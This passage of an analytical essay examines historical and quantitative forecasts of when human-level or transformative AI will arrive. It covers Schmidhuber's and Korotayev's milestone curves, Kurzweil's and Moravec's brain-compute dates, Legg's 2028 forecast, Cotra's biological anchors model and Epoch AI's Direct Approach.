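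Schmidhuber allows each date a generous error of "not much more than 10 percent". Because the error is a percentage of the distance to Omega, the permitted range around 3100 BCE is about a thousand years wide. On a logarithmic scale, the permitted ranges cover 29% of the timeline, so an event placed on it at random would have a 29% chance of fitting one of them. He also names several developments for most dates, and some fall well outside that margin. Luther published his theses in 1517, which is 523 years before 2040 instead of 640, an error of 18%. The Mongol Empire was at its largest around 1280, about 760 years before 2040, an error of about 19%.

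The choice of recent entries depends heavily on who writes the list. Schmidhuber lists the theory of universal AI, which comes from his own field, alongside the World Wide Web, and he asks whether people will one day count it as a milestone. The entries for 2020 and 2030 were forecasts when he wrote them.

He says he may have noticed patterns that suit him and ignored others, because he was born in 1963, would like to see Omega, and suspects that he shouldn't expect to live long past 2040. More generally, he suggests that people, and the history books they write, may give the same amount of space to ever longer periods as they go further back. There might be one chapter for the last 40 years, another for the 40 before that, and then one each for the preceding 80 and 160. Important events would then always seem to be speeding up towards the present, whenever the reader lived. He thinks this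 may be why there have always been plenty of prophets announcing that the end is near.

### Whether the acceleration is only in the eye of the beholder

Schmidhuber's suggestion resembles the Weber–Fechner law in psychology, which states that people judge differences by ratio. People notice the weight of a coin added to a letter but not to a suitcase. Applied to time, the law would make the first aeroplanes and the first spacecraft, fifty years apart, seem to belong to different eras, while a fifty-year gap in the Bronze Age would go unnoticed. Someone who picked milestones by this feeling would space them evenly on a logarithmic scale and get a hyperbola that ends soon after their own time.

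Korotayev (2020), in *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, accepts that this effect can produce a hyperbolic series. But he maintains that the lists of Modis and Panov show the pattern mainly because evolution and history really did accelerate hyperbolically.

Korotayev's later paper contains evidence that bears on this objection, although he doesn't offer it there as an answer. He compared the milestone rate in Panov's list with world population and found a correlation of 0.997, where 1 would be perfect. Other people estimated world population for other purposes, so a historian's sense of what is important should not affect the estimates. Korotayev also cites calculations by Alexey Fomin that population grew by a factor of about 2.8 between one of Panov's human milestones and the next, while the gaps between milestones shrank by a similar factor. Alexander's loop between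 people and inventions could explain this.

The correlation between population and the rate of milestones is weaker evidence than it appears. Population was roughly proportional to 1/(2027 − t) until the 1960s, and so is the rate of milestones in any list spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale of time before 2027. The two would correlate almost perfectly even if whoever wrote the list had spaced it by feel. Human population also can't explain the pattern before humans existed, which is most of the four billion years that the curve covers.

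History surely sped up, since technology changed far more between 1800 and 2000 than in any two centuries of the Stone Age. But a list of milestones cannot measure how much it sped up, because the person who writes the list decides how many milestones each period gets.

Older lists could help to separate the explanations. A list from 1900 should converge early in the twentieth century if the pattern comes from perception, but around 2027 if it comes from a real process that ends then. The best-known early attempt supports both explanations. According to Korotayev, the American historian Henry Adams calculated in 1909 when history's acceleration would end, and got 1921 by one version of the calculation and 2025 by another.

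### Explosion or slowdown

People who accept the curve still disagree about what should happen at t*. In *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, Nazaretyan (2017) expects a "crucial global polyfurcation", a point from which civilization could go in several different directions, near the middle of the century. He attributes this forecast to independent calculations by Australian, Russian and American researchers. Korotayev objects that the Australian, Graeme Snooks, and the American, Kurzweil, never calculated such a point from their lists, and that Panov's calculation gave 2004.

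Korotayev concluded in 2018 that technology will not suddenly advance many times faster around 2029. He expects the milestones to follow the same course as world population, whose growth began to slow decades before t*. He thinks the milestones have already begun to slow too, so t* marks roughly where a long acceleration turns into a long deceleration. Modis and Panov also came to expect or study a slowdown.

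This is a sensible reading, but its support comes from population and economic data, not from the lists, which stop in the 1990s and show no sign of a slowdown. The comparison with population also fails if AI can do the inventing.

Korotayev has since co-written a far bolder forecast. In a Russian article, Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev (2025) say the probability of human-level AI by 2027–2029 is "close to one". The milestone curves cannot justify that confidence, because they contain no information about AI and their dates could easily be off by decades.

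The curves imply dates that could in principle be checked. If Modis's list had continued on Korotayev's formula after 1995, the next milestones would have come in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, each supposedly comparable to the industrial revolution. An AI researcher might nominate the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, and an epidemiologist might nominate the pandemic of 2020. Somebody else could treat everything in AI since 2012 as a single unfinished milestone and conclude that milestones are arriving later than the formula predicts. Unless the people who make these lists agree in advance on what counts as a milestone, each of these choices can be defended.

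## 2028, 2029 and 2045: dates from computer power compared with the brain

Kurzweil based his dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity, on the price of computing. He estimated how many calculations per second a human brain performs, plotted how many $1,000 would buy each year, and looked for the year in which the line reaches the estimate. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already used this method to arrive at 2010. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, started from similar curves and arrived at 2028.

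The point where the trend line for computer power crosses the estimate for the brain gives a date for hardware. A date for AI also requires an assumption about when people will have a program worth running on that hardware, and most of the disagreement is about that assumption.

### The brain and the price curve

In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil estimates that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He describes a hundred trillion connections between neurons all computing at once, which works out to 200 calculations per second each. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, uses 10^16 for one brain and 10^26 for the human race, counted as ten billion people.

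Kurzweil's view of the price curve changed over time. In a 1995 speech, published as *Turing's Prophecy* (Kurzweil, 2001), he said that the computing speed a given sum buys had doubled every 18 months for more than a century. In *Merging of Mind and Machine*, in Scientific American, he said that the doubling time had shrunk from three years (before 1950) to two years (until 1966) and then to one year. *Ray Kurzweil* (Ludwig, 2004) reproduces four forecasts from an essay Kurzweil wrote in 2001. They assume that the doubling time keeps shrinking. Each row below needs 100,000 times more computing per dollar than the row before, or 16.6 doublings.

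| Computing power | Year | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| One brain for $1,000 | 2023 | |
| One brain for one cent | 2037 | 10 months |
| All human brains for $1,000 | 2049 | 9 months |
| All human brains for one cent | 2059 | 7 months |

The shrinking doubling time has little effect on the first date but brings the later ones forward considerably. If computing power per dollar kept doubling every year from 2023, $1,000 would buy as much computing power as all human brains combined in 2056 instead of 2049.

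### What fixes 2029 and 2045

The year 2029 depends on two forecasts in the 2005 book. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia's article on it, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy computing power equal to one brain's by around 2020, and expected brain scanning to yield an effective model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. Together these would let a computer pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanging typed messages cannot tell the machine from a person. The date depends more on the scanning than on the hardware, because the scanning comes later. The book's appendix puts the hardware in 2023, but that delay would not necessarily change the 2029 date.

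For 2045 he used a much larger quantity. On the website for *The Singularity Is Near*, he says that the machine intelligence created in that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary with page references by a group that studies AI forecasts, shows where the billion comes from. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s and the world to spend at least $10^12 a year on computing. The rest is multiplication:

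$10^12 / $1,000 = 10^9 purchases a year

10^9 × 10^26 = 10^35 calculations per second added each year

10^35 / 10^26 = 10^9 times the human race

The factor of a billion is therefore just the number of $1,000 purchases in a trillion dollars. Knowledge (XXG) says that in 2045 $1,000 alone will buy a billion times the power of all human brains, which would require hardware a billion times cheaper than the book's figure.

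Kurzweil chose the threshold of a billion, and it does not follow from the arithmetic. On the same assumptions, as AI Impacts sets out, the world would be adding one human race's worth of computing every year in the early 2030s, but Kurzweil decided that this was not a profound enough expansion of intelligence to count as the Singularity. If he had set the threshold at a million times the human race, his curve would have given about 2041.

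The curve also has to become very steep. In the book, $1,000 buys about 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, so reaching 10^26 by 2045 takes 30 doublings in about 13 years, or one every five months. Kurzweil also gave a less cautious figure in a list of dates printed by Computerwoche, where $1,000 buys the computing power of a thousand brains by 2030, or 10^19 calculations per second. From there, the doubling time needed to reach 10^26 by 2045 is nearly eight months.

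### Moravec's dates

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10^13 calculations per second. He expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* lists 2010 as his prediction for AI.

The hardware came early. By December 2009, Legg had seen a personal computer with two high-end graphics cards run at around 10^13 operations per second, though it probably cost well over $1,000. Supercomputers were already far faster, but nobody had built human-level AI with them.

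By then Moravec had revised his estimate. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), he started from the retina, which he thought had the best-understood function of any part of the nervous system. A program needs about 10^9 instructions per second to detect edges and motion as well as a retina does. The brain is roughly 100,000 times larger than the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second. This was ten times his earlier figure, but his date for cheap machines to match the brain still moved earlier, to the 2020s, because computers had been getting cheaper faster than he had assumed.

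The retina is a sensible starting point because engineers can compare it with programs that do the same work. But the method assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computation per gram as the retina, and nobody could check that without programs that do what the rest of the brain does.

### From an uncertain brain to an uncertain date

Someone who still believes in the method could say that Moravec's estimate was simply too low. How much room there is for that reply depends on how well anyone knows the true figure. Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the evidence for Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). One of his methods counts the signals that cross the connections between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 connections, each passes a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, and imitating the effect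 of one signal might take between 1 and 100 operations:

low end: 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13

high end: 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21.

The range from 10^13 to 10^17 covers a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. That is 13 years of uncertainty if computing per dollar doubles every year, and 27 years if it doubles every two years. The table keeps Kurzweil's date of 2023 for a $1,000 machine with 10^16 calculations per second and varies only the estimate for the brain.

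| Estimate for the brain | Doublings from 10^16 | Date at one doubling a year | Date at one every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | −10 | 2013 | 2003 |
| 10^15 | −3.3 | 2020 | 2016 |
| 10^16 | 0 | 2023 | 2023 |
| 10^17 | +3.3 | 2026 | 2030 |
| 10^21 | +16.6 | 2040 | 2056 |

Kurzweil knew about this problem and thought it minor. When told in 2000 that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than he supposed, he replied that an error by a factor of a thousand would delay his forecast by nine years, a million by 17 years and a billion by 26 years. The logic is sound, and it explains why these forecasters were not much troubled by rough estimates. But his figures are right only if computing power doubles every ten or eleven months. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian report on an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, says that the computing power a dollar buys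 grew about 1.5-fold a year over the past decade, doubling every 20 or 21 months. At that pace, the same three errors would cause delays of 17, 34 and 51 years.

The slower pace undermines the 2045 date even more. If $1,000 had bought 10^16 calculations per second in 2023, as Kurzweil predicted, and that number then grew 1.5-fold a year, it would reach 10^26 in about 2080.

### Legg's 2028

Legg made his forecast while he was a researcher in a theoretical neuroscience unit at University College London. *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) begins with a graph of the fastest supercomputers of the previous fifty years. He used it to predict about 10^18 operations per second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. He concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle to AGI, and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms.

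He looked to neuroscience for these. He thought the brain's system for learning from reward was already fairly well understood, and the experts he asked expected to understand it fully within ten years. He called the cortex, which does much of the perceiving and planning, "the really tough nut to crack", and did not expect neuroscientists to help much with it for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would produce a substitute within ten years, from techniques such as deep belief networks, an early kind of many-layered neural network.

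In October of that year he had combined these ideas in a talk. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, reports its three assumptions about the early 2020s: desktop computers would run at 10^15 operations per second, researchers would have powerful learning algorithms like deep belief networks, and they would understand reward learning in the brain fairly well. Many groups would then work on brain-like designs, and the promising designs would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than a desktop.

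A particular year cannot be calculated from any of this. Legg had been predicting 2025 for about ten years, and in 2009 he tried to state his beliefs more exactly. He still thought 2025 was the most likely year, but his average was 2028, and he was 90% sure that AGI would come between 2018 and 2036. He said the later average did not mean he had become more pessimistic, only that he had noticed how much probability he gave to the 2030s.

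In the comments on *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Carl Shulman asked how Legg could be 90% sure of an 18-year window when people with comparable knowledge disagreed. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed neuroscience, AGI and computing trends together gave similar dates, but admitted that this was quite likely selection bias. Another commenter said his own estimate from 2008 gave the same year as Legg's.

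Such agreement is weak evidence, because everyone involved was looking at the same curves. Legg's 2028 and Kurzweil's 2029 are even more closely connected. According to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*, Legg said in 2023 that his interest in AGI went back to reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 2001. The book convinced him that computing power and the world's data would both grow exponentially for decades. (His prediction of 2025 would slightly predate his reading of the book if "ten years" was exact.) The two dates should therefore count as only slightly more than one argument.

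### How the forecast has aged

At the end of 2011 Legg restated his forecast as a lognormal distribution with its mode in 2025 and its mean in 2028, assuming nothing as disruptive as a nuclear war. Those two numbers determine the rest. Measured from the start of 2012, the mode is 13 years away and the mean is 16, so

e^(1.5σ²) = 16 / 13, which gives σ = 0.37

median = 13 × e^(σ²) = 14.9 years, or late 2026

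Half of the probability in Legg's old distribution therefore fell before the end of November 2026. If AGI had not arrived by then and Legg had learned nothing else, the distribution would give about a one in seven chance of AGI before 2028, and its median would move to 2031.

Legg has kept the 2028 date. According to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, he was still "comfortable" in September 2026 with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. In late November, Inc. Russia reported that he had raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%. He raised it during a run of mathematical and physical results produced with AI, including a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Clay Mathematics Institute has yet to recognise. His original reasoning supports a much lower number than 65%, so any justification for the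 new figure has to come from what AI systems have done since 2011.

Legg may also be predicting an easier milestone now than he was in 2009. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI, which Legg expects three to six years later, covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. In 2009 he wrote only of "roughly human level AGI". If he meant something like minimal AGI, he has kept to his date for over fifteen years, but if he meant full AGI, it has slipped to the early 2030s.

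Legg has proposed a way to settle whether AGI has arrived. A system would have to pass a broad set of tests of ordinary human thinking, and then teams of people with full access to its workings would have to search for months without finding a weak point. The standard is demanding, but somebody would still have to decide which tasks are typical. In 2009 Legg predicted that when AGI arrived, sceptics would deny it. When executives at Nvidia and OpenAI claimed in 2026 that it had arrived, he was among those who called the claim premature.

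### Whether hardware brings the program

Someone can know how many operations per second a brain performs without knowing which operations to perform. Al Fin (2009) made this objection to Legg within weeks, in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*. He argued that human intelligence is not algorithmic, so fast machines would not lead to it automatically, and that inventors usually take longer when they have no working design to copy. He offered little support for the first claim, which is stronger than he needed, but the second is a fair reason to predict a later date.

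In 2011, Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued against Kurzweil that computer prices may fall exponentially, but understanding of the brain does not grow that way, because each discovery tends to reveal further complications. They called this the "complexity brake". Kurzweil replied that the genome, which contains the brain's initial design, compresses to about 50 million bytes, so the design cannot be hopelessly complicated. The genome's size limits how long the design is, but it doesn't show how long people will take to discover it, since even a short design can be extremely hard to find.

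Legg's more useful answer was that more computing power gives researchers "a more powerful tool with which to hunt for the right algorithms" and lets them use less efficient ones. Suppose testing an idea takes 10^20 operations. A machine that performs 10^13 per second needs about four months for each test, and one that performs 10^16 needs under three hours. A researcher with the faster machine can test a thousand bad ideas in the time the slower machine takes to test one. Moravec had argued similarly in 1998 that AI improves at about the pace at which researchers get access to faster computers.

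This reply connects hardware to software, but if progress depends on how much searching people can afford, the year in which one brain's worth of computing costs $1,000 has no special importance. The forecaster needs to know the cost of the search instead, which Ajeya Cotra later tried to estimate from figures for the brain.

### What events have borne out

Legg's hardware forecasts did well. The supercomputer Frontier passed 10^18 operations per second in 2022, two years later than he predicted. Kurzweil's forecasts were less accurate. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that tim333 and kelseyfrog discuss on the forum Hacker News, has a theoretical peak of 3,356 trillion operations per second. It went on sale in 2025 for $1,999, so $1,000 bought about 1.7 × 10^15 operations per second, a sixth of what Kurzweil expected by 2020 or 2023. That peak is for very low-precision arithmetic. At the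 32-bit precision common in earlier computing, the card is about thirty times slower. Since nobody knows what precision the brain's "calculations" correspond to, the choice of precision alone can shift the point at which computers match the brain by five doublings of computer power.

Brain scans had not produced a model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. In 2024 neuroscientists published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has around 140,000 neurons, compared with some 86 billion in a human brain. AI companies instead trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and images. If a machine does match people by 2029, it will have been built by a different method from the one on which Kurzweil based the date.

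Legg's expected route to AGI was closer to what happened. He thought machine learning would produce AGI before neuroscientists understood the cortex, and that graphics cards would help, having read that they sped up the training of deep belief networks about a hundredfold. Most of the techniques he named fell out of use. In 2011 he also predicted that within eight years somebody would build an impressive "proto-AGI" that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could caption images, chat, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm, appeared in 2022. It was over two years late and could not process sound, but the prediction was still quite close for one made before the deep learning boom.

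A date can also turn out right because errors cancel. According to *Что будет после AGI*, the efficiency of training algorithms grew three- to sixfold a year over the past decade, while computing per dollar grew 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, computing per dollar grows 58-fold in ten years. Kurzweil's curve, if it doubles every year, gives 1,024-fold, so it would have been too optimistic by a factor of 18. But even threefold yearly gains from algorithms make the same hardware about 59,000 times as productive after ten years, and companies also spent far more than $1,000 on a machine. If AI arrives on Kurzweil's date, better algorithms and larger budgets will have more than made up for hardware that got cheaper more slowly than he predicted.

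The forecasters may also have made their own dates more likely to come true. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, partly because he thought AGI was feasible within a few decades, and the company's successes persuaded others to invest. If his forecast comes true, it will still have been accurate, but the growth in computing power would explain only part of its success.

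## 2050 and 2040: dates from a model of training compute

A forecaster who knows when a computer will match one brain still doesn't know how much computing power it will take to find the right program. In a 2020 draft report known as "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much computing power people would need to train a transformative model and when somebody could afford it. She arrived at a date near 2050. Her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and 60% by 2050, and Epoch AI lists her median at that point as 2040.

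In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra defines transformative AI as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Annual growth would rise from about 3% to about 32%.

Cotra's model estimates the year in which somebody could pay for enough computing power to train transformative AI, which may differ from the year it arrives. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) quotes her caveat about this difference. She expected the model to overstate the chance of transformative AI within a few years, because collecting data, testing systems and satisfying regulators also take time. She expected it to understate the chance by 2075, because people might have found another way to build it by then. For dates 10 to 50 years away, she used the output as a rough estimate of the chance that transformative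 AI will have arrived.

### The anchors

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra made several estimates of how much computation it took to produce human intelligence in nature, and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | What it counts | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes while growing up | 5% |
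| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks of seconds to minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, on tasks of minutes to days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, on tasks of weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems computed in the course of evolution | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. The first five weights add up to 80%, her probability that 2020 machine learning techniques would work with a large but not astronomical amount of computing.

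The lifetime anchor is the simplest, and Cotra gave it little weight. If a brain performs 10^15 operations per second, the figure Carlsmith thought was probably enough, then it performs 10^24 in 10^9 seconds (about 32 years). OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, so this anchor implied that transformative AI was almost affordable already.

The three horizon anchors carry most of the weight. They assume that a transformative model would be about as big as a brain, but that people would have to train it as they train other neural networks, which learn far less from each example than a person does. The calculation is

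training compute = operations per second × seconds per data point × number of data points

The "seconds per data point" are the effective horizon, which is roughly how long the model has to work before it gets feedback. A language model gets feedback on each word as soon as it predicts it, so its horizon is about one second. A model learning to run research projects might work for weeks before it gets any.

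Suppose the model performs 10^16 operations per second and needs 22 trillion data points, which a commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* gives as the report's median. With a horizon of 32 seconds, in the middle of the short range, training takes 10^16 × 32 × 2.2 × 10^13, or about 7 × 10^30 FLOP. A nine-hour horizon multiplies that by a thousand, and a one-year horizon multiplies it by a million.

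The evolution anchor is higher still. According to Epoch AI, the anchors range from 10^24 FLOP, at the low end of the lifetime anchor, to 10^52 FLOP, at the high end of the evolution anchor.

### From an amount of computing to a year

Cotra used three forecasts to turn the requirement into a date. She estimated that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double every 2.5 years. She expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed for a given result about as quickly. She also expected spending on the largest training run to rise steeply, then level off at around 1% of the richest country's economy.

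The essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes the distance to be covered as twelve orders of magnitude, which from GPT-3 leads to 10^35 FLOP. At Cotra's rates, the cost of a result that would have taken 10^35 FLOP with the methods of 2020 falls like this:

| Year | Doublings since 2020 (hardware + algorithms) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0 | $1 billion billion |
| 2030 | 4 + 4 | $3.9 million billion |
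| 2040 | 8 + 8 | $15 trillion |
| 2050 | 12 + 12 | $60 billion |

A buyer prepared to spend $300 billion, about 1% of the American economy today, could afford that much computing in 2047. The full model repeats this calculation for the range of possible requirements. The result was an 8% chance that the computing would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052.

### Why Cotra moved to 2040

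Between 2020 and 2022 Cotra's probability for 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. She converted this into a likelihood ratio by comparing the odds:

(0.35 / 0.65) / (0.15 / 0.85) = 3.05

What she saw and thought of in those two years would therefore have to be about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

Most of the change in Ajeya Cotra's estimate, from 2050 to 2040, came from further thinking. The first reason she lists is that she had lowered the bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can do, especially in science. By 2022 she thought that automating most machine learning research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon automate the rest. For example, if people would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI developers working ten times as fast would need only one.

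The lower bar also made short horizons more plausible. Cotra had assumed that a transformative model must learn new skills efficiently, and that training this ability would take long tasks that use a lot of computing. She hadn't seen evidence that the ability was starting to take less computing to train, but she decided that a model could speed up AI research without it. She therefore gave more weight to the possibility that making language models as big as brains would be enough. These models have a one-second horizon, so training one takes about a thirtieth of the computing at the middle of her old short-horizon anchor.

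Other changes did come from data. She had underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or nearly ten, which equals about four years of progress at the rates she assumed. AI had also done better than forecasters expected on several benchmarks, and progress in deep learning had not stalled. Her simple trend lines had also left out the extra research that profits from AI would fund.

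She wasn't sure that she had moved her dates far enough or for the right reasons. She had a motive to hold back, because a big change would make her earlier work look worse. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and for two years people had constantly told her that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early.

Her dates have since moved earlier again. In October 2025 she told 80,000 Hours that AI better than any human expert at every task done remotely on a computer would come "probably in the early 2030s". In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of the year, and thought it much more likely within three to five years. By then she worked at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In November METR estimated that AI development at Anthropic had roughly doubled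 in speed, mostly because of AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She offered this as the result of a simple extrapolation, not as a median date. The early 2030s remain her most recent date for a broad milestone, though her 2026 statements suggest an earlier one.

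### The estimate that went wrong

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the error in the original date mainly to one input. The essay draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the growth rates in a later version of the model with data and projections from Epoch AI. Cotra had expected effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Crox's figure was 10.7-fold, which combined 3.6-fold growth in computing power with 3.0-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency, compared with Cotra's rate of about 1.3-fold for algorithms.

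Twelve orders of magnitude of growth from GPT-3 take 21.6 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year and 11.7 years at 10.7-fold. Raising only the rate for algorithms, from 1.3 to 3.0, cuts the 21.6 years to about 13, which accounts for most of the difference.

Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computing it took to match AlexNet, a 2012 program for recognizing images. By 2019 it took 44 times less, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a halving every 2.5 years instead, reasoning that researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model that nobody has built.

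Her caution explains only part of the error. The study's own rate, about 1.7-fold a year, is still far below 3.0. Later research found that measured progress is much faster on hard tasks, where plenty of improvements remain, than on easy ones like matching AlexNet.

The growth rates also determine how much the choice of anchor matters. The largest training runs in 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A target of 10^31 FLOP is 20,000 times larger, so if training compute grows fivefold a year, reaching it takes log(20,000) / log(5), or 6.2 years. The table shows the times for other growth rates and for a target of 10^35 FLOP.

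| Growth assumed | Factor per year | Years to 10^31 | Years to 10^35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rate for effective compute | 3.6 | 7.7 | 14.9 |
| Computing power fivefold, same algorithms | 5 | 6.2 | 11.9 |
| Crox's rate, from Epoch AI's data | 10.7 | 4.2 | 8.1 |
| Computing power fivefold, algorithms threefold | 15 | 3.7 | 7.1 |

The two targets differ by a factor of 10,000, but at the fastest growth rate, 15-fold a year, they are only 3.4 years apart. The waits to 10^35 are also somewhat too long if that figure assumes the algorithms of 2020. With algorithms improving threefold a year, one operation in 2025 achieved as much as 243 operations in 2020. At 15-fold growth, this shortens the wait by about two years.

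Training costs, however, could make the date later than the table suggests. Suppose the first run costs $500 million and computing per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year. On the fastest row, the run that reaches 10^31 then costs about $40 billion, which the largest technology companies could pay, and the run that reaches 10^35 costs about $2.5 trillion. Nobody is likely to spend that much on one model unless AI has already transformed the economy. If the true requirement is close to 10^35, spending will slow before anyone reaches it, which could delay the date by many years.

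### Whether the brain is relevant at all

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that a figure for one can't be used to estimate the other, much as no one can work out how much electricity AI will use from the brain's 20 watts. How much computation AI needs depends on what researchers know, and they could at any time find a method that makes the old estimate irrelevant. He also noted that AI forecasters tend to produce a date about thirty years away whatever their method.

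Karnofsky replied that he valued the anchors mainly as bounds on the answer. Evolution produced human intelligence by blind trial and error, so people with as much computation as evolution used, who can also design things deliberately, should be able to produce it too. If someone finds a better method, AI will come sooner, and the anchor will still be a valid upper limit.

This is a good defence against the charge that the numbers are meaningless, but the upper limit is less certain than it sounds. To repeat evolution's search, researchers would also need an environment rich enough to reward intelligence, and the anchor doesn't include the computation needed to simulate one. Evolution may also have been lucky. If intelligent life appears on only one planet in a million, people would still find themselves on one of those planets, and the computation evolution used on Earth would understate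 what a typical search needs.

The lifetime anchor gave the lowest estimate, 10^24 FLOP. Companies have trained models with hundreds of times that much compute, and none has transformed the economy so far. This rules out the estimate, although Cotra's range for the anchor extended well above it.

Bounds this far apart are useful only if computing grows quickly. Covering the 28 orders of magnitude from 10^24 to 10^52 takes 50 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 27 at 10.7-fold, assuming that growth never slows. The blogger Nostalgebraist made this complaint at the time, saying that the model mostly repackaged the assumption that computers would keep getting cheaper. He also said in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress, which turned out to be the one that mattered, was weak.

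Yudkowsky expected earlier dates than Cotra because he thought that if existing methods would only succeed in the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that he was right to expect an earlier date, but that no such new method has appeared, and AI has improved mostly through more computing and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra assumed. The essay also finds that the odder anchors hardly affected the result, because the high and low ones cancel out. A model that keeps only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same date. The essay's author can't tell whether this was due to good design or luck.

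The width of the forecast deserves more criticism than its centre. Cotra's model gave transformative AI less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as many forecasters now consider most likely. Within two years, Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organization Apollo Research, identified a reason. The model used a wide distribution for the computing required but a single value for the rate of algorithmic progress. If Cotra had entered a range for that rate, such as 1.3-fold to 3-fold a year, the model would have given early dates a much higher probability.

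### The Direct Approach and later models

In May 2023 Epoch AI released the Direct Approach, a model based on scaling laws rather than comparisons with the brain. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that describe how a language model's errors shrink as training compute grows. The Direct Approach uses them to estimate how much compute would make a model's writing indistinguishable from a person's over a text as long as, for example, a scientific paper. The argument is that a system that could write such papers on demand could also do the work behind them, which would be transformative.

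Suppose each word a model writes gives an ideal judge 0.01 natural-log units of evidence that a machine wrote it. A judge who starts from even odds needs ln(9) = 2.2 units, or 220 words, to be 90% sure. For the judge to need 2,200 words, each word must give a tenth as much evidence. In the scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022, the avoidable error falls roughly as compute to the power −0.15, so a tenfold reduction takes 10^(1/0.15), or nearly five million, times as much compute. Human judges are less observant than ideal ones, so the Direct Approach assumes they need more text.

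Epoch AI's default inputs gave a median date of 2036 and a 70% chance by 2050. The researchers described these figures as extrapolations of trends, not as their overall view. The method improves on an analogy by using measurements, but it extends the scaling law far beyond the experiments behind it. It also treats perfect imitation as the goal. That requirement is too high if a model can transform research while writing in a style that anyone could spot, and too low if a model can produce convincing papers about experiments that don't work.

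Later models changed other parts of the calculation. In 2023 Tom Davidson added a feedback loop to Cotra's model, in which AI speeds up AI research before it can do all of that research. This moved the median ten years earlier, from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's version, the date moved another 13 years earlier, to 2030. The AI Futures Project still uses a compute requirement but, as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains, no longer bases it on the brain. The group instead extends the three trends that Kokotajlo compared, in task length, help to programmers and revenue, to the level at which it expects AI to replace programmers.

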